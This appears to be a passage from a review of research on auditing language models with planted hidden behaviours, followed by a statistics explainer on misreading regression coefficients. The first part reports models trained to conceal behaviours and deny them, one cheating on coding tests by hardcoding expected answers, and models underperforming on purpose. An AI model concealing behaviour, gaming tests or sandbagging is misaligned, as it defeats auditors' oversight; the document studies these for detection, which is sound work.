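| Examples and logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Examples and sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Examples and circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| Tree voting on ten examples | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

When the models gave no explanation, relevance patching removed about a fifth of the errors that the agent made with examples alone, and gradients removed about an eighth. The logit lens, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing made no reliable difference.

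The difference between gradients and examples alone is more certain than their overlapping intervals make it look, because both agents worked on the same models and cases, and much of the spread comes from some rules being harder than others. The agent with gradients also did better in each of the three scenarios.

True explanations helped the agent more than any internal tool did. The agent was still wrong in almost a fifth of cases with them, partly because each explanation covers only the branch of the tree that applies to its case. A tree with four fields has sixteen branches, and the agent sees only ten cases. False explanations lowered the agent's score by about two points. The drop was probably small because a false rule tends to conflict with some of the ten answers, so the agent could check it.

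Tree voting uses neither internal access nor a language model. It generates 200,000 random decision trees, keeps only those that match all ten answers, and has them vote on each new case. This did about as well as gradients in all three groups, and about as well as relevance patching where the explanations were false. Knowing the right family of rules therefore helped about as much as looking inside the network. But an auditor of a real language model does not know whether its behaviour follows a small decision tree.

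The benefit also depended on how hard the rule was. For rules with one field, ten examples alone gave 94.4% accuracy, so no tool could add much. With two fields, relevance patching raised accuracy from 83.9% to 90.4%. With four fields, accuracy was only 60.8% with relevance patching, compared with 57.2% for examples alone.

Even on those hardest rules, the agent was much better at identifying the fields that mattered when it used relevance patching. Zhong and colleagues report an F1 score of 56.7% with relevance patching and 34.0% without. This score is high only if the agent names most of the right fields and few wrong ones. But a tree with four fields has fifteen branching points, and an agent that knows the fields still has to work out what happens at each one. So a list of important features can be largely right and still be a poor guide to what the model will do.

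### What the tools were reading

To find out why most of the tools failed, Zhong and colleagues examined the scores each tool gave to the five two-valued fields in the 80 car models trained without explanations. They calculated how much of the variation in scores depended on which field was being scored (colour or condition, say), and how much additional variation depended on whether the model's rule used that field.

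| Tool | Variation due to which field it is | Further variation due to whether the rule uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 3% | 56% |
| Gradients | 5% | 19% |
| Logit lens | 47% | 2% |
| Sparse autoencoder, features weighted by rarity | 33% | 0.2% |

The labels of the active autoencoder features mentioned the car's condition 110 times on average in models whose rule ignored it, and 123 times in models whose rule used it. The features correctly show that the model has processed whether the car is new or used, but the model does this under either kind of rule. The labels therefore give an auditor little help in determining whether condition affects the answer.

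Zhong and colleagues call their setting favourable, and conclude that tools that do poorly here are unlikely to solve harder auditing problems. That may underrate sparse autoencoders. The ones they used came from earlier work on Gemma, before the rule was planted, so there was no particular reason to expect a feature that represented it. They tried mixing general text into the fine-tuning data to keep the model closer to the original, but this did not help. Still, an autoencoder might do better on a behaviour the model learned in its original training.

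They also had an AI coding agent, Claude Code, try to improve on these methods. It tested 78 variants over about 25 hours, and the best one scored only one or two points higher than relevance patching.

### A limit on what internal signals can add

Let D be the examples, V the model's explanation, W the tool's output, X a new case and Y the model's answer to it. Write Acc*(D, V) for the accuracy of the best possible predictor that knows D, V and X, and Acc*(D, V, W) for the best one that also knows W. Zhong and colleagues prove that

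0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X)).

The quantity I is conditional mutual information. It measures how much learning W reduces uncertainty about Y, on average, for someone who already knows D, V and X. Its unit is the nat because the formula uses natural logarithms.

Suppose the examples leave an auditor undecided, with a 50% chance of yes, and the tool shifts this to 60% or 40% equally often. The auditor's accuracy rises from 50% to 60%. The tool supplies 0.020 nats of information, so the limit is √0.010, or 10 points, almost exactly the actual gain. Now suppose the auditor is already 90% sure of yes, and the tool shifts this to 95% or 85%. The best guess is yes in both cases, so accuracy does not change, although the formula allows a gain of up to 8.5 points.

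The best predictor always picks the more likely answer, so its accuracy is ½ plus the average distance between the probability of yes and ½. Learning W cannot increase that distance by more than it changes the probability. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, completes the proof by limiting how much the probability can change on average for a given amount of information.

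The theorem implies that the value of internal access depends on what the auditor already knows. If the model's explanation states the whole rule, or the auditor has already queried the case, Y is already determined and W adds no information. Consistent with this, relevance patching led by about ten points when the agent had only three examples and no true explanations, and its lead shrank as the number of examples grew.

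An ideal predictor can ignore a useless tool, so the lower limit of zero holds for it. Real agents can do worse with a tool than without it, as they did with circuit tracing, whose output was up to 200,000 tokens (words or parts of words) long.

### Finding behaviours that a model hides

In these experiments, the agent could not ask the model any further questions. An auditor who can ask more questions is in a stronger position, and the bound suggests that internal tools should matter less in that case.

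Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, tested auditors of this kind. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. Some versions learned the behaviour from sample conversations and others from invented documents describing it. Each version was then trained not to confess, either by imitating evasive answers or through a method called KTO that also penalises confessions. The 14 behaviours, each planted in two ways and hidden in two ways, gave 56 models.

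The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It chatted with the target, used one extra tool and made ten guesses, succeeding if any was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times for each combination of target and tool.

Chatting alone succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool succeeded in 58.0%, using a helper model to write the openings of many different texts for the target to continue. Two similar tools succeeded in 53.2% and 51.6% of runs. The first had the target write the user's side of the conversation, and the second prefilled the target's replies. All three tools use only the target's inputs and outputs, but they can't be used in an ordinary chat window.

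Internal tools raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models, which had been trained on documents and then trained to imitate evasive answers. On models trained with KTO, the tools lowered the rate by three to four percentage points. The worst tool added a direction to the target model's activations that was meant to make its answers more honest, and the success rate fell to 22.3%. Targets altered in this way often output confessions to faults they did not have, which misled the investigator.

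This does not show that outputs inherently reveal more than internals. Without the helper model, the same three query-based tools did no better than plain chat. Sheshadri and colleagues also filtered the internal tools' output in several stages, but the comparison still partly reflected how much engineering went into each tool. The best tool also suited the models trained on documents, because it asked them to write more text of that kind. No tool raised success by more than 2.1 points on the hardest group of models, which were trained on conversations and with KTO.

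An investigator can have relevant internal evidence and fail to use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of programming problems, but the investigator asked general coding questions and missed the cheating. With a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, features about AI governance led the investigator to ask the right questions, and success rose from 1 of 16 runs to 8 of 16. Prefilling with the helper model succeeded in 15 of 16.

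*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) studied models' secrets instead of their behaviours. One set of models gave hints about a word that they would not say. Another followed an encoded instruction without revealing it, and a third gave advice that assumed the user's gender while denying that they knew it. A small language model had to guess each secret.

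When Cywiński and colleagues asked for the secret directly, prefilling led to the right guess more than 90% of the time for the instruction and the gender. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders also improved on the plain reply in those two settings, but by less. The researchers explain that a model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, so the secret may not be in its activations. For the secret word, almost no method worked, although prefilling did better when they asked for the word in another language.

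Human auditors have played similar games. In a 2025 study, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in its reward. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three of four teams found the hidden objective. In another 2025 study, by Taylor and colleagues, black-box access was not enough to identify models that underperformed on purpose. These results suggest that people can succeed at such audits and that queries sometimes fail, but four teams are too few to compare tools, and a team cannot play again once it knows the answer.

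Two more recent papers tried to predict a model's later behaviour from its activations. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) trained a linear probe to estimate, partway through a model's reasoning, how likely the model was to show a given behaviour later. The probe did much better than random guesses or the dataset average, but these are weak baselines because neither uses what the model has written so far.

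*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) compared methods for predicting a reply the model had not yet written, using multiple-choice questions such as whether it would open with a greeting. The best method was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Such predictions could help stop a harmful reply in advance, but an auditor who can run the model can just read the reply.

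### Planted flaws and random examples

Researchers planted all the hidden rules, behaviours and secrets in these experiments, and how they did so can determine which tools work. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained two sets of models on little besides the secret. The models' activations were then biased towards the secret even when it was irrelevant, which made internal tools look unrealistically good at finding the hidden word. They corrected this by adding ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data.

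*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) argues that the problem is general, and that how easy such a model is to interpret depends strongly on how it was trained. The kind of flaw also matters. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an auditor looked for planted biases in models that reason about medical cases. Three internal tools helped it find racial biases, but one of them, steering, lowered its success rate on age biases by 21 percentage points. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours would also help with those that arise naturally.

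A further limit of the experiment by Zhong and colleagues is that the agent could not choose its examples. In one case, the rule depended only on fuel economy. The model had accepted cars that did 25, 27, 29 and 30 miles per gallon and rejected all those that did 35 or more, so the highest accepted figure could be anything from 30 to 34. An auditor free to choose examples could have found it with at most three more queries.

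Claude Code proposed changing the inputs and querying the model again, but the experiment's rules forbade it. This may explain part of the gradients' advantage, because an auditor could learn something similar by changing one field at a time.

*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) uses a more realistic design. Its auditor, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, writes code to query a medical model on any inputs it chooses. In a side condition, the auditor also gets the weights of two neural networks.

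### Do auditors need more than queries?

Casper and colleagues argue that access to a model's internals helps auditors find flaws that black-box tests can miss. There are too many possible inputs to test, so the results of a black-box audit depend on which inputs the auditor thinks to try. A developer who knows the tests can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. With full access, auditors could use gradients to search for inputs that make the model fail, change its activations, or fine-tune it to see whether dangerous abilities resurface.

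They add that internal evidence can help show that a model doesn't do something. An auditor might query a chatbot to see whether it panders to users' political views. Finding no examples would be some evidence that the chatbot doesn't adapt its answers to users' politics. It would be stronger evidence if no classifier could tell from the chatbot's activations whether a user is conservative or liberal.

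The car models' activations encoded a car's condition whether or not the rule used it, so finding a user's politics in a model's activations would not prove that its answers depend on them. Failing to find the user's politics would suggest that the answers do not depend on them, but a classifier that the auditor has not tried might still detect them.

The experiments weaken one part of the case for access, since current tools for reading activations have not made auditors much better at predicting or finding behaviour, and clever querying has often helped more. But most of Casper and colleagues' argument concerns other uses of access. The experiments with hidden rules, hidden behaviours and secrets did not let the auditor fine-tune the target or search for failures with gradients. The only internal tools that helped consistently with the hidden rules were based on gradients.

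*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access as the minimum for an audit, and leaves open when auditors need more. A sensible first step would be fuller query access, including prefilling and free text completion, since these were the most effective tools and reveal nothing about the weights. Gradients are useful when auditors can make only a few queries and the model's own explanations are unreliable. Casper and colleagues point out that developers could offer such access without handing over the model, by running the auditor's analysis on their own servers or inviting auditors to work on site.

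Information about training may be as useful as either. In the experiment by Sheshadri and colleagues, tools succeeded on average 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, and the groups differed only in how the models had been trained. Text completion with the helper model found over 80% of the behaviours that came from documents but was much less useful for the rest. An auditor who knew how a model had been trained would therefore know whether that tool was worth trying.

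## Why is the size of a coefficient not a measure of importance?

A coefficient in a linear model is the change in the output when its feature rises by one unit and the other features stay the same. Sorting the coefficients by size therefore doesn't necessarily rank the features by importance.

The size of a coefficient is a misleading measure of importance. It depends on the unit someone chose for the feature, and it describes the change in the output when that feature changes and the others stay the same, which may be impossible. The output may also be on a scale that few people think in, such as log-odds. If the coefficient was estimated from data, another sample would have given a different number, which is a problem when people read it as a fact about the world.

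### Units and spread

Suppose an estate agent's model of monthly rents subtracts 20p for every metre between a flat and the station, and £15 for every floor the tenant has to climb. The coefficients are −0.2 and −15. If the agent measures distance in kilometres instead, they become −200 and −15. Distance now has the coefficient that is larger in magnitude, although every predicted rent is the same.

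*Scaling regression inputs by dividing by two standard deviations* (Gelman, 2007) reports a regression of the logarithm of men's earnings on their height. The slope was 0.024 with height in inches, 0.00096 in millimetres and 1,549 in miles.

Choosing sensible units helps only if the features can be measured in a common unit. King (1986), in *How Not to Lie with Statistics*, imagines a regression in which every apple a person eats per week prevents 1.5 visits to the doctor a year, and every orange prevents 0.25. For someone who will eat just one more piece of fruit, the apple is better. But if an apple costs 50 cents and an orange 5 cents, a dollar buys two apples, which prevent three visits, or twenty oranges, which prevent five. King then adds a third feature, the person's opinion of doctors on a scale from 1 to 10, with a coefficient of 2. Opinions and apples have no common unit, so he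 concludes that comparing their coefficients is meaningless.

The usual remedy is to standardise, which means multiplying each coefficient by its feature's standard deviation (roughly, how far the values typically lie from their average). Many analysts also divide by the outcome's standard deviation. If distances in the agent's files have a standard deviation of 500 metres, the result for distance is −100 in either unit. If the number of floors has a standard deviation of 2, its result is −30, so distance ranks higher.

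This solves the problem of units but makes the score depend on the sample. In a small town where distances to the station have a standard deviation of only 50 metres, the same 20p per metre gives −10, and floors rank first. King shows the same effect with three data points, where the feature is 2, 4 and 4 and the outcome is 5, 5 and 6. The slope is 0.25 and the standardised coefficient is 0.50. He then adds a fourth point exactly on the fitted line, with a feature value of 20 and an outcome of 9.5. The slope stays at 0.25, but the standardised coefficient rises to 0.98, because the feature's standard deviation grows about sevenfold and the outcome's less than fourfold.

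A feature's standardised coefficient can change even when nothing about that feature has changed. Let y = x₁ + x₂, where the features are independent and both have a standard deviation of 1. Dividing by the standard deviation of y gives each a standardised coefficient of 0.71. In a second population, x₁ has a standard deviation of 3, so its standardised coefficient is 0.95 and that of x₂ falls to 0.32. *Structural Coefficients in Recursive Models/Evils of Standardization*, a set of teaching notes from the University of Notre Dame, warns that two such populations can look completely different when only one variance differs. *The fallacy of employing standardized regression coefficients and correlations* (Greenland, Schlesselman and Criqui, 1986) also objects to epidemiologists using these numbers as measures of effect.

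Gelman accepts that standardising does not make coefficients comparable between datasets or reveal causes, but recommends it anyway as a default. People run regressions routinely and usually leave the features in whatever units the data file happened to use, which is worse. He divides each numerical feature by two standard deviations instead of one, so that its coefficient compares a low value with a high one. This matches yes/no features, whose coefficients already compare the two extremes. (A yes/no feature that splits the population in half has a standard deviation of 0.5, so going from no to yes covers two of them.)

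In his example, a regression predicts where 989 respondents to a 1992 American election survey place themselves on a scale from 1 (strong Democrat) to 7 (strong Republican). Before rescaling, the coefficient was −0.98 for being black and 0.49 for parents' party. Rescaling raised the coefficient for parents' party to 1.66. The 0.49 is the predicted difference between people whose parents were one point apart on a scale, and the 1.66 is the predicted difference between people with fairly Democratic parents and people with fairly Republican ones.

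King and Gelman disagree less than it seems. A standardised coefficient measures how much the output varies with a feature in a particular population. The agent needs that number to explain why rents differ around town, so its dependence on the town is not a defect. It is the wrong number for a tenant who wants to know how much the rent changes with another 100 metres from the station. King accepts that standard deviations may be the natural unit for some psychological scales, but he wants analysts to justify the choice for each feature.

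### Features that move together

It is easy to change one entry on a form and leave the rest alone, but in the data the features may hardly ever vary separately. Estimates then become imprecise. For an ordinary regression on n cases, the estimated variance of a coefficient is

Var(ŵⱼ) = s² / [(n − 1) Var(xⱼ)] × 1 / (1 − Rⱼ²),

where s² is the variance of the errors the model leaves, and Rⱼ² is the share of feature j's variation that the other features can predict. Statisticians call the last factor the variance inflation factor. If a feature has a correlation of 0.9 with the only other feature, Rⱼ² is 0.81, the factor is 5.3, and the coefficient's standard error (its typical sampling error) is 2.3 times what it would be without the correlation. At a correlation of 0.99, the standard error is 7 times as large.

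If one feature duplicates another, the formula divides by zero. Suppose y = 2x₁ and x₂ always equals x₁. The data then determine only the sum of the two coefficients, so every pair (a, 2 − a) fits perfectly, including (2, 0), (1, 1) and (−98, 100). The last pair makes both features look very important, in opposite directions.

Many analysts penalise large coefficients, which is called regularisation. Ridge regression penalises the sum of the squared coefficients. Here that sum is a² + (2 − a)², which is smallest at a = 1, so ridge returns (1, 1), or slightly less because the penalty also shrinks the total. Lasso penalises the sum of the absolute values. That sum is 2 for every a between 0 and 2, so (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0.3, 1.7) are equally good, and which one the analyst gets depends on the software's procedure.

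Units also matter more with a penalty. Without one, changing a unit rescales the coefficient but doesn't change the predictions. Suppose the second column records the same quantity as the first in a unit half as large, so that x₂ = 2x₁ and the coefficients must satisfy w₁ + 2w₂ = 2. With a very small penalty, ridge returns (0.4, 0.8), so the second column contributes 1.6 of the total slope of 2. Lasso returns (0, 1), which drops the first column. This is one reason to standardise features before fitting a penalised model, even for someone who doesn't intend to rank them.

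The even split from ridge is stable from one sample to the next because of the penalty. The coefficients (1, 1) and (2, 0) fit the data equally well, so the even split is not evidence that the two features matter equally.

### The wage example

*Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models*, a page in the documentation of the Python machine learning library scikit-learn, shows several of these problems in real data. The data come from a 1985 American survey and cover 534 people. A linear model, fitted with almost no penalty, predicts the logarithm of their hourly wage. The table gives four of the model's coefficients, with percentages and scaled values calculated from them.

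| Feature | Coefficient | Change in predicted wage | Coefficient × standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not in a union | −0.117 | −24% | −0.04 |
| One more year of education | 0.055 | +13% | 0.14 |
| One more year of experience | 0.035 | +8% | 0.43 |
| One year older | −0.031 | −7% | −0.36 |

The model predicts the base-10 logarithm of the wage, so a coefficient of 0.055 means multiplying the wage by 10 to the power 0.055, or about 1.13. The documentation, however, describes the coefficients as dollars per hour.

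Union membership has the largest raw coefficient in the model, but after scaling it falls far behind experience, age and education. The scaled coefficients are still not as safe to compare as scikit-learn's developers say. In their next check, the developers refitted the model 25 times, each time leaving out a different fifth of the data. The coefficients for age and experience varied widely, and whenever one was positive the other was negative.

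In all five rows shown in the documentation, age equals education plus experience plus 6, and the column averages fit this formula to within 0.01 years. The survey therefore seems to have calculated "experience" from the other two columns for nearly everyone, as the number of years since the person left school. Two people with the same education and age can hardly differ in experience.

Substituting that relation into the model gives

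0.0547 × education + 0.0350 × experience − 0.0309 × (education + experience + 6)
= 0.0238 × education + 0.0041 × experience − 0.185.

So a model without age can make almost the same predictions. In that model, a year of experience adds 1% to the wage instead of 8%, and its scaled coefficient is 0.05 instead of 0.43, about the same as the coefficient for union membership. A year of education adds about 6% instead of 13%. The 13% figure compares people of the same age and experience but different education, and the data include hardly any such people.

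The developers then tried two stronger penalties. With ridge, age and experience both got small positive coefficients that were more stable. Lasso dropped one of the two, and the coefficients again varied a lot between refits. The ridge model was about as accurate as the original, so accuracy gives little reason to prefer one model's coefficient for age over the other's. The developers add that a feature dropped by lasso may still be related to the outcome.

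Occupation creates a different problem, because the sizes of its coefficients depend on an arbitrary baseline. It has six categories, each with its own coefficient, and adding the same number to all six and subtracting it from the model's constant changes no prediction. In this model, the slight penalty makes the six add up to about zero, so management gets 0.091 and service work gets −0.091. Many programs instead leave out one category, the reference, and measure the others against it. The coefficient for management would be 0.182 with service work as the reference and 0.091 with clerical work. The choice of reference therefore determines whether management has a larger coefficient than union membership, whose coefficient is 0.117 in size.

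The gap between management and service workers is 0.182 under every coding, which means that management workers earn 52% more than otherwise similar service workers. The gap between union members and non-members is 31%. These two percentages can be compared, but they don't account for how many people belong to each group.

### Interactions

In the function y = 2x₁ + x₁x₂, the coefficient of x₁ is 2. Suppose x₂ averages 10, and an analyst centres it by subtracting that average. Writing c for x₂ − 10, the same function becomes

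y = 2x₁ + x₁(10 + c) = 12x₁ + x₁c,

and the coefficient of x₁ is now 12. Raising x₁ by one unit always changes y by 2 + x₂, whichever way one writes the function. The coefficient of x₁ gives this change only for cases where the other variable in the product is zero, and centring moves the zero.

In Gelman's election example, centring changes the sign of the income coefficient. The model lets the effect of income depend on political ideology, which runs from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative). The effect of one step up in income is −0.43 + 0.15 × ideology. The raw income coefficient, −0.43, is therefore the effect at an ideology of zero, which is not on the scale, so it doesn't show that richer people lean Democratic. At the midpoint, 4, the effect is 0.17 towards the Republicans. After centring and rescaling, the coefficient is 0.41.

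### Logistic regression

The coefficients of a logistic regression are in log-odds. A coefficient of 1 means that each one-unit increase in the feature multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7. That raises a probability of 50% to 73%, but 90% only to 96% and 1% only to 2.7%.

The coefficients also change when an analyst adds a predictor that is unrelated to the features already in the model. Suppose a bank sends reminders to randomly chosen borrowers, half of whom have a record of missed payments. A reminder raises the repayment rate from 10% to 50% among borrowers with such a record, and from 50% to 90% among the others. It multiplies the odds of repayment by 9 in both groups, so a model that includes the payment record gives the reminder a coefficient of ln 9 = 2.20. A model without the payment record compares the overall rates, 30% and 70%, which give an odds ratio of only 5.4 and a coefficient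 of 1.69.

The drop comes from averaging probabilities and then converting the averages to odds. It isn't due to confounding, because the bank chose at random who got a reminder. The reminder adds 40 percentage points to the probability in each group and overall.

Mood (2010), in *Logistic Regression*, warned sociologists about this with artificial data on university entry. The coefficient of IQ rose from 0.80 to 0.99 when she added sex, which was unrelated to IQ but strongly related to entry. She explains the effect by imagining a hidden propensity to enter university. Logistic regression fixes the variance of the unexplained part of that propensity at 3.29. When a new predictor explains more of it, the whole scale stretches, and the other coefficients grow with it. If the true coefficients of two unrelated features are β₁ and β₂, leaving out the second reduces the first to about

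β₁ × √(3.29 / (3.29 + β₂² Var(x₂))).

The formula gives 0.67 when β₁ = 1, β₂ = 2 and the variance is 1. Mood's 1,000 simulations averaged 0.61, so the formula somewhat understates the reduction.

Neither of the bank's coefficients is wrong, because 1.69 describes the change in the overall repayment rate and 2.20 describes the change among borrowers with the same record. Comparing coefficients between models, samples or groups can mislead, because the amount of unexplained variation may differ. Mood notes that unexplained variation of this kind does not affect the order of the coefficients within one model.

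### Significance and cause

A statistically significant coefficient can belong to an unimportant feature, though readers of regression tables may take significance as a sign of importance. Significance depends on the t-statistic, which is the coefficient divided by its standard error. If a feature and the errors both have a standard deviation of 1, and the feature's true coefficient is 0.01, then t averages about 0.1 with 100 cases, far from significant. With a million cases it averages about 10, which is overwhelming evidence that the coefficient isn't zero, but the feature still accounts for only 0.01% of the variation in the outcome.

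Within one model, ranking features by t does have a meaning. Rearranging the variance formula gives

tⱼ = ŵⱼ × SD(xⱼ) × √(1 − Rⱼ²) × √(n − 1) / s.

The last two terms are the same for every feature. The rest is the coefficient times the part of the feature's spread that the other features cannot predict. *Which variables have the biggest effect?*, a University of Houston teaching note based on work by Johan Bring, shows that standardising coefficients by this remaining spread therefore ranks features in the same order as their t-statistics. This ranking reflects what each feature adds to the others, so two near-duplicates can both come last even if predictions would get much worse without the pair.

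People also read coefficients as causal effects. Westreich and Greenland (2013), in *The Table 2 Fallacy*, describe a mistake named after the table where medical papers usually print regression results. In their example, researchers want to know whether HIV infection raises the risk of stroke. Age and smoking may affect both infection and stroke, so the model includes them. If nothing else confounds the comparison, the coefficient for HIV is the total effect of infection. But the coefficient for smoking leaves out any harm smoking does by making infection more likely. If smoking adds 2 points to a risk score directly and another 1 point through infection, its coefficient is 2 although its total effect is 3. The coefficient for age leaves out the effects of age through both smoking and infection.

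An unmeasured factor can make this worse. Suppose stress leads people to smoke and also causes strokes. The coefficient for HIV is still right, because adjusting for smoking blocks the path from stress to infection. The coefficient for smoking is wrong because it includes some of the effect of stress. The coefficient for age is wrong too, even if stress has nothing to do with age. If people tend to smoke more as they get older, a young person who smokes as much as an old one is probably under more stress, so comparing people of different ages who smoke the same amount also compares people under different amounts of stress.

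Westreich and Greenland recommend that researchers report only the coefficient they designed the model to estimate, or fit a separate model for each effect. According to *Revisiting the Table 2 fallacy*, which tests the problem on almost three million Californian births, researchers still commonly report all the coefficients together.

The same problems apply to education in the wage model. Scikit-learn's developers warn that able people may both study for longer and earn more, which would exaggerate the effect of education. But the model also holds occupation fixed, so the coefficient leaves out any gain from getting into a better-paid occupation. The first error raises the coefficient and the second lowers it, and the data do not show which is larger. A feature with no relation to the outcome can also get a large coefficient because it cancels noise in another feature.

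### What people do with coefficients

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) tested what people gain from seeing a model's coefficients. In a series of pre-registered experiments, 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with help from a linear model. The model used either two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight. Half the conditions displayed the coefficients with a plain description of the model, and half presented the same model as a black box. Participants practised on ten apartments, seeing the true price each time, and were then tested on twelve new ones.

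Participants who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were better at working out what the model would predict. But the researchers did not find that these participants followed its predictions more closely. Participants who saw the coefficients were also worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra information overloaded them.

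The experiments show that people can understand a linear model well enough to predict its output and still be worse at judging when it is wrong. This is relevant to Rudin's case for readable models, because she expects them to help people find faults. It does not refute her case, since she had in mind analysts who work on a model for months, and these participants had a few practice examples. The experiments also did not test whether people mistake large coefficients for important features.

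### When ranking by coefficient is sound

The size of a coefficient comes closest to measuring importance in a randomised experiment with several yes/no treatments. Suppose a bank tests three changes to its reminder letter and tosses a separate coin for each change and each borrower. For every feature, going from 0 to 1 means making that change. The coin tosses keep the features almost uncorrelated, and no hidden trait of the borrowers can influence who gets which letter. If a linear model of repayment gives one change a coefficient of 4 percentage points and another a coefficient of 1, the first has about four times the effect of the second, apart from sampling error. Even if the changes interact, each coefficient estimates the average effect of its change over the combinations of the other two.

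The requirements for ranking features without an experiment depend on what the ranking is meant to show. Ranking how strongly a linear model's output responds to each feature requires only that the features share a unit and do not interact. In the bank's credit model, £1,000 of income adds 3 points and £1,000 of card limit adds 2, so the score responds more to income per pound. This holds however closely income and card limits are correlated, because it concerns the bank's formula and not its customers. A missed payment lowers the score by 40 points. Missed payments and income have no common unit, but the ratio of their coefficients still has a clear meaning: it takes about £13,300 of extra income to make up for one missed payment.

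A claim that one feature accounts for more of the differences between applicants' scores than another depends on how much each feature varies among those applicants as well as on the coefficients, so it holds only for them. If the features are correlated, their contributions overlap, and it is safer to treat a closely related group as one feature. For a claim about borrowers rather than the formula, the ranking should also stay the same when the model is refitted on different samples. A causal claim also requires a reason to think that each coefficient in the ranking is free of confounding and measures the same kind of effect.

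## Why can a feature unrelated to the outcome get a large coefficient?

Suppose a disease raises the level of a marker in the blood by 3 units. The normal level is 10 in men and 14 in women, and the disease is equally common in both. Healthy men then have a reading of 10, ill men 13, healthy women 14 and ill women 17. If half the patients are women and half of each sex are ill, no single cut-off on the marker classifies more than 75% of patients correctly, because healthy women have higher readings than ill men. But a linear model can subtract the right baseline for each sex:

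illness = (marker − 10 − 4 × woman) / 3,

where "woman" is 1 for women and 0 for men. The result is 1 for every ill patient and 0 for every healthy one.

The coefficient is 1/3 for the marker and −4/3 for sex. The coefficient for sex is four times as large in magnitude, although sex alone does not help predict whether a patient is ill. Sex still has a large coefficient after standardising, at −0.67 compared with 0.83 for the marker.

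Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) describe a similar case in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*. They warn that a clinician could conclude that sex is associated with the disease, or even causes it. They add that a doctor who knows a feature is unrelated to the disease could see its high score and wrongly decide that the model can't be trusted.

Sex is a suppressor variable here, which means that it is unrelated to the outcome by itself but improves the prediction by cancelling noise in another feature. The simplest example has two features,

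x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d,

where s is the outcome and d is a disturbance independent of s. Then x₁ − x₂ = s exactly, so the weights are 1 and −1. If d has four times the variance of s, x₁ alone can account for 20% of the variation in s, x₂ alone for none of it, and the two together for all of it.

x₂ is useless alone but becomes informative once x₁ is known. If x₁ is 5, then s is 4 when x₂ is 1, and 0 when x₂ is 5. *cc-Shapley* (2026) explains this in causal terms. Both s and d affect x₁, so x₁ is a "collider", and holding a collider fixed creates an association between its causes even if they are otherwise independent.

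### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists ran into this problem when they began training linear classifiers on brain recordings. A classifier might learn to tell, from dozens of sensors, which hand a person is imagining moving. Its weights, drawn on a map of the brain, do not reliably show where the activity happens. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) warns that a surgeon who relied on such a map could cut the wrong tissue and miss the right tissue.

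In one of their examples, the first of two sensors averages 1.5 during one task and −1.5 during the other, while the second averages zero during both. The sensors' noise has variances of 1.02 and 0.15 and a covariance of −0.30. The best classifier gives the second sensor twice the weight of the first, and its output has a correlation of 0.92 with the task, compared with 0.83 for the first sensor alone. Both weights are positive, so the sign of a weight does not always identify a suppressor. The second sensor's weight is larger partly because its readings vary much less. Multiplying each weight by its sensor's standard deviation gives 1.81 for the first sensor and 0.77 for the second, still far from the zero one might expect for a sensor with no signal.

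The same thing can happen with features measured at different times rather than in different places. A classifier that detects the brain's response to a sound may subtract the activity just before the sound from the activity just after it. Reading its weights as a measure of the response then makes it look as if the brain responded before the sound.

Haufe and colleagues explain the problem by distinguishing a filter from a pattern. The filter is the set of weights that best extracts a signal from the data. The pattern describes how strongly the signal appears in each feature. A filter has to both amplify the signal and cancel the noise, and a single weight doesn't show how much of it serves each purpose.

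For a linear model, the pattern can be derived from the filter. Let ŝ = w₁x₁ + … + wₚxₚ be the model's output, with every variable measured from its average. Write each feature as a multiple of the output plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with the output:

xⱼ = aⱼŝ + εⱼ.

Taking the covariance of both sides with ŝ removes the remainder and leaves Cov(xⱼ, ŝ) = aⱼ Var(ŝ), so

aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, ŝ) / Var(ŝ).

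In matrix form, the covariances are Σw, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the features. For the example with s and d, they are

Cov(x₁, ŝ) = (Var s + Var d) − Var d = Var s,
Cov(x₂, ŝ) = Var d − Var d = 0.

Dividing by Var(ŝ), which equals Var s, gives 1 and 0, the amounts of s in x₁ and x₂. With a single output, the division changes only the scale, so many people leave it out and call (Var s, 0) the pattern. With several outputs, the formula becomes A = ΣWΣ_ŝ⁻¹, where Σ_ŝ is the covariance matrix of the outputs. This formula requires that no output be a linear combination of the others.

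The algebra requires little beyond a linear model and a remainder uncorrelated with the output. Interpreting the result as a fact about the signal also requires a correct model, because, as Haufe and colleagues point out, a pattern is only as correct as the model it comes from. For example, if a penalty on large weights leaves them at 1 and −0.5, the output is s + 0.5d. Its covariance with x₂ is then half the variance of d, so the pattern, like the weights, wrongly links the suppressor to the signal.

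According to Haufe and colleagues, one can interpret the weights directly only if the features are uncorrelated. Even then, the covariance for feature j is wⱼ Var(xⱼ), so weights and patterns are guaranteed to rank the features the same way only if the features also have equal variances.

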